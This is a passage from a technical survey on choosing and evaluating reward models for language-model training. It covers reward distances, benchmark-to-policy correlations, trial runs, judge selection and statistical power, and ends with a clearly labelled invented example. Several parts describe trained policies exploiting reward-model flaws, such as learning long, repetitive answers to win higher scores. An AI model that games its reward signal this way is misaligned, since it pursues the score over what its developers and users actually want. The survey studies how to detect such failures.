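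According to Fluri and colleagues, similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose the starting policy writes the three answers in the same proportions as the data. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, the policy that maximizes the penalized score gives the bad answer less than 1% of the time. With 0.2 it does so 13% of the time, and with 0.05 almost always. A stronger penalty helps in this case, but for any fixed coefficient, a high enough score for the bad answer would overcome the penalty.

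The theorem covers the worst case and does not establish how often real reward models fail this way. The best-of-N curve gives evidence about a particular reward model, but only for answers common enough to appear in the sample.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for a distance between two reward functions that limits regret without any training. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison and introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), takes two steps. It first removes reward shaping, meaning bonuses along the way that do not change which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

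$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance ranges from 0 for identical rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the distance. For reward models that score whole answers, removing shaping is roughly the same as subtracting each prompt's average score before calculating the correlation.

The EPIC paper proves a bound on the regret of optimal policies, and in its experiments the distance to the ground truth predicted how well policies would do, even in unseen environments. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance of EPIC's type guarantees that a small value always limits how much ground-truth reward a policy can lose while its proxy reward rises. STARC distances provide this more general guarantee. One of them, described in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*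 (2024), replaces each reward function with the smallest equivalent one, divides that by its length, and takes half the distance between the results. This value gives both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret.

These guarantees are hard to use with language models. STARC's calculation covers every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{940}$ answers of 200 tokens. A developer can only estimate a distance from a sample, so the estimate has the same weakness as a fixed test. In the earlier example, where one answer in 500 has the defect, giving the defective answers a score of 6 raises the correlation-based distance only from 0.38 to 0.41 but lowers the true gain at N = 1,000 from 2.29 to −2.29. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC's adjustment evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where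 their values are inaccurate.

Both distances also need a numerical ground-truth reward for every answer used, which preference labels do not provide. This restricts the distances mainly to simulated environments, tasks that a program can check, and synthetic studies with a gold reward model. A developer can calculate the distance between two candidate reward models without a ground truth, but a large distance shows only that they disagree, not which one is right. A developer who has trusted scores for a large sample of answers can also use them to draw the best-of-N curve, which would have exposed the defect.

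## Confirming a choice with trial training runs

Policy gradient training can make an answer common even if it never appeared among a thousand samples from the starting policy. The most direct way to compare reward models is therefore to train the same policy with each one and compare the resulting policies. This takes far more compute than running a benchmark. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, but each of their PPO runs occupied 16 GPUs for two days. If the benchmark uses one GPU, a PPO run takes as much GPU time as about 5,800 benchmark evaluations. Most developers can try only a few candidates this way, and results from so few are easy to misread.

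### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues ran the main early experiment that linked benchmark results to trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The human-preference part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models, with votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena. The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts from five evaluations with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from a single language model. They dropped most prompts on which that model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, because their answers give a reward model little to choose between.

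To find out which measurements predict training results, one study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine popular reward models. The model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-scoring answer was labeled "chosen" and an answer at a random rank "rejected", with the same random ranks used for every reward model. DPO on these pairs then produced one policy per reward model. For six days, Chatbot Arena users compared these policies and three unmodified models without knowing which was which. Each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons, enough for 95% intervals of roughly ±10 points.

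The table combines the resulting scores with accuracies from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary by the same team. The two middle columns cover only hard prompts. The rank correlation measures how well each reward model ordered the 20 language models as a whole.

| Reward model | Arena score of policy | Accuracy on human votes | Rank correlation across language models | Accuracy on correctness |
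|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% |
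| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% |

The untrained policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The best policy would beat the untrained one in only about 55% of votes.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the correctness data predicted less well, and mathematics was the most informative of its five subjects. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. The rank correlation across language models predicted almost nothing, because averaging over many answers cancels errors that remain in individual training pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, put the 20 language models almost perfectly in order but agreed with users on only 56.6% of individual pairs.

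With nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which come from a team that included several of the benchmark's authors. For the hard-prompt accuracies in the table, the correlation is 0.71 with all nine reward models and 0.28 without those two. The users voted blind, so the Athene policies' lead is probably real, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether accuracy can rank the other seven.

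### What later experiments found

Malik and colleagues also measured PPE accuracy for the 17 reward models in their PPO experiment. Across all 17, accuracy on the human votes has a correlation of 0.89 with the PPO results. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, that correlation falls to −0.29, and the correlation for the correctness part is −0.72. The experiment is not a replication, because it trained policies with PPO and scored them on standard evaluations instead of human votes, but it does show that PPE's predictions may not carry over to another training method and another measure of success.

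Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more favorable result in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts about the knowledge, values, safety norms and language of ten cultures. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO, then tested the policies on three multilingual evaluations of cultural knowledge. Accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variance in the results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench.

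This is good evidence that accuracy can predict training results when the test closely matches the task. The relationship held even though the reward models were built on different base models. GPT-4o helped write the benchmark's prompts, checked its labels and graded the policies on two of the three evaluations, which could inflate the agreement between the benchmark and the training results. The third evaluation has fixed correct answers, so it is less exposed to this problem.

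### Designing the runs

**Policy.** The trial should use the policy the developer plans to train, because different policies need different reward models. If that takes too much compute, a trial with a smaller model from the same family can show that a reward model is easy to exploit, but it cannot determine which of two similar reward models is better. Shang and colleagues used policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and their main comparison still took 156 runs.

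**Training method.** Trial runs should use the same algorithm, group size and treatment of scores as the planned run. Without normalization, the effective strength of the KL penalty varies with each candidate's score scale, even at the same coefficient. Shang and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the mean of each training batch's rewards and dividing by their standard deviation.

A random sample of the planned training prompts is enough for a trial, with some held back for evaluation. Shang and colleagues found nearly identical improvements on training and held-out prompts after two passes over about 9,800 prompts, though the results could diverge with longer training. The evaluation should also cover abilities that training might damage. In one of Lai and colleagues' runs, the policy's score on the chat evaluation Arena-Hard rose from 26.5 to 53.1, while its score on competition mathematics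 fell from 67.6 to 58.3. The average alone would have hidden this loss, because it rose over the eight evaluations.

**Seeds.** Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a difference is chance. If both candidates have $n$ runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between their averages is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $t$ is 2.78 for three runs each and 2.31 for five. The averages must therefore differ by about 2.3 standard deviations with three runs and 1.5 with five. Fixing the seed does not remove the variation. In Shang and colleagues' experiment with all-or-nothing rewards, runs with the same seed could succeed or fail because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. The developer should report every run, since an average can conceal a collapse.

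**Stopping point.** Reward models that improve a policy fastest at first can harm it later, so the trial should continue well past the first gains. Reporting the best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did, shows what a careful developer could achieve, but it hides later declines and favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the best will look about 1.5 points better than it is. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. The developer should also report the score at the end of the run, to show any later decline.

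### Choosing the judge

Human judgments come closest to the ground truth, but detecting small improvements requires many of them. If a policy's true win rate against another policy is 55%, about 780 judgments give an 80% chance of showing that it is better. At 52%, it takes about 4,900. Programs can check thousands of answers cheaply and do not have the reward model's biases, but they cover only tasks with checkable results.

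A frontier language model can judge almost any answer, though it may favor longer answers or a particular style. Win rates from different judges, including different versions of a model, are not directly comparable, so all candidates for a policy need the same judge. Shang and colleagues used a GPT-4 model for three policies but had to switch to GPT-4.1 for the fourth because OpenAI had withdrawn the older version.

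A stronger reward model is the cheapest general judge. Shang and colleagues used one to score 5,000 answers each time they evaluated a policy. This method can be circular, because a candidate that shares training data or a base model with the judge may also share its errors, and the judge will count those errors as quality.

Suppose that true quality and the judge's errors each have a variance of 1. Candidate A's errors also have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's. Candidate B's errors have a variance of only 0.5 and are unrelated to the judge's. If everything is normally distributed and errors are unrelated to quality, best-of-16 gives these average gains:

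| Candidate | True gain | Gain according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A, shares errors with the judge | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| B, more accurate and independent | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The judge picks the worse candidate by a wide margin, and adding prompts or seeds would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Such shared preferences exist. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did, and training data had a similar effect. Shared preferences may also have helped the five Skywork candidates when Shang and colleagues used a Skywork model as the ground truth.

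The judge should therefore have a different base model and different preference data from every candidate. If the public documentation does not show whether it does, a second judge of another kind is a useful check. Human raters should also compare a few hundred answers from the leading policies, especially where the automatic judges disagree.

### How little a small comparison can establish

Researchers use the same kind of trial to validate new metrics, by testing whether a metric ranks reward models in the same order as their training results. The number of reward models limits what they can conclude. The table shows the Spearman correlation needed for significance at the two-sided 5% level, and roughly how strong the true correlation must be for an 80% chance of reaching significance.

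| Reward models | Correlation needed | True correlation for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 17 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

A metric with a true correlation of 0.5 would be useful, but in an experiment with 13 reward models, the measured correlation would usually not be statistically significant. A non-significant result from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence against a metric.

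Showing that one metric is better than another is harder still. Suppose one metric correlates with training results at 0.7, the other at 0.4, and the two correlate with each other at 0.6. With 13 reward models, this difference is not statistically significant, and about 43 would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. Training four policies with each of the 13 reward models does not provide 52 independent observations, because a peculiarity of one reward model can affect all four of its results.

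Trying many metrics also makes it more likely that a high correlation will appear by chance. Frick and colleagues' two main comparisons cover 49 combinations of metric and category for human preferences and 25 for correctness. If all 74 were useless and independent, at least one would still reach a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models about 40% of the time. The real combinations overlap, which lowers this chance, but the highest correlation found is still likely to be higher than the true one.

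Researchers need to test a metric chosen this way on reward models they didn't use to choose it. New prompts alone are not enough, because the same nine reward models would still have the same peculiarities. Researchers should fix the formula, tolerance and weights before the test, and include reward models from other families.

### An invented example with three candidates

This example and its results are invented. A company wants to improve a customer support assistant. Its staff currently judge 60% of the assistant's answers acceptable. The company has three candidate reward models, X, Y and Z. X and Y give continuous scores, while Z counts how many items on a short checklist an answer satisfies.

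The company tests all three candidates on 500 prompts. It measures specificity at 75% discriminative ability because no candidate reaches 95%. It then trains the assistant with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and three runs per candidate. Support staff judge the selected answers and the trained policies' answers.

| Test | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | 88% | 83% | 79% |
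| Reward variance on a common scale | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Groups of eight answers without signal | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Specificity | 22% | 41% | 70% |
| Acceptable answers, best-of-16 | 82% | 75% | 71% |
| Acceptable answers, best-of-1,000 | 64% | 77% | 72% |
| Acceptable answers after 100 training steps | 73% | 67% | 63% |
| Acceptable answers after 400 training steps | 61% | 76% | 69% |

X leads on accuracy and variance, Z on specificity, and Y in the longer training run. X has low specificity because it nearly always gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score. This does little harm at N = 16, but at N = 1,000 the selected answers are long and repetitive. The policy trained with X learns to write such answers between steps 100 and 400.

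If the company plans to use best-of-16, it should choose X, whose 7-point lead over Y is about three standard errors with 500 prompts. It can skip the training runs, but it should repeat the test before raising N above 16.

If the company plans to train with GRPO, it should choose Y. Results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, so a difference of more than about 4.5 points is significant, and Y leads Z by 7 points. If the company had stopped the trial at step 100, it would have chosen X, and its selection regret would have been 94% by step 400. Z improves the policy slowly because many groups provide no training signal, so a more detailed checklist might make it competitive.

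If the company wants to filter a dataset, none of these tests is enough, and it would have to test the quality of the answers each candidate keeps.

The company should first run the tests that take little compute, but use them only to remove candidates with a fault that matters for the intended use. Choosing the winner on accuracy alone would have removed Y. The table gives the approximate compute per candidate, based on Malik and colleagues' figures, in units of one RewardBench 2 run. It assumes that each trial run is a tenth as long as one of their PPO runs, and it leaves out the compute for sampling the test answers, which all candidates share.

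| Stage | Computing cost | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | 1 | None |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | Under 1 | Preference labels, shared by all candidates |
| Variance and ties | Under 1 | None |
| Specificity | Under 1 | Labels for equally good answers, shared by all candidates |
| Best-of-N curve up to 1,000 | 60–70 | Grades for each candidate's selected answers |
| Three short training runs | About 1,700 | Grades for each trained policy |
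| One full training run | About 5,800 | Grades for the trained policy |

### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers can check a claim about a reward model benchmark only if its authors publish the details that could change the result. Malik and colleagues listed the scores of every reward model and trained policy, which is why others can recalculate the correlations without the flipped-label models. A report should state:

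- the scoring rule, the treatment of ties, the number of items and the uncertainty of each score;
- where the prompts and answers came from, who labeled them, how often the labelers agreed, and any known overlap with reward model training data;
- the policy, training algorithm, KL coefficient, score normalization, group size and training prompts;
- the number of runs per reward model, the result of each run, including failures, and the rule for choosing checkpoints;
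- the judge's exact version, and any base model, training data or developers that it shares with the candidates;
- the number of reward models behind each correlation, the individual results, and which models the authors trained themselves or deliberately weakened;
- every metric the authors tried, and whether they tested the recommended one on new reward models.
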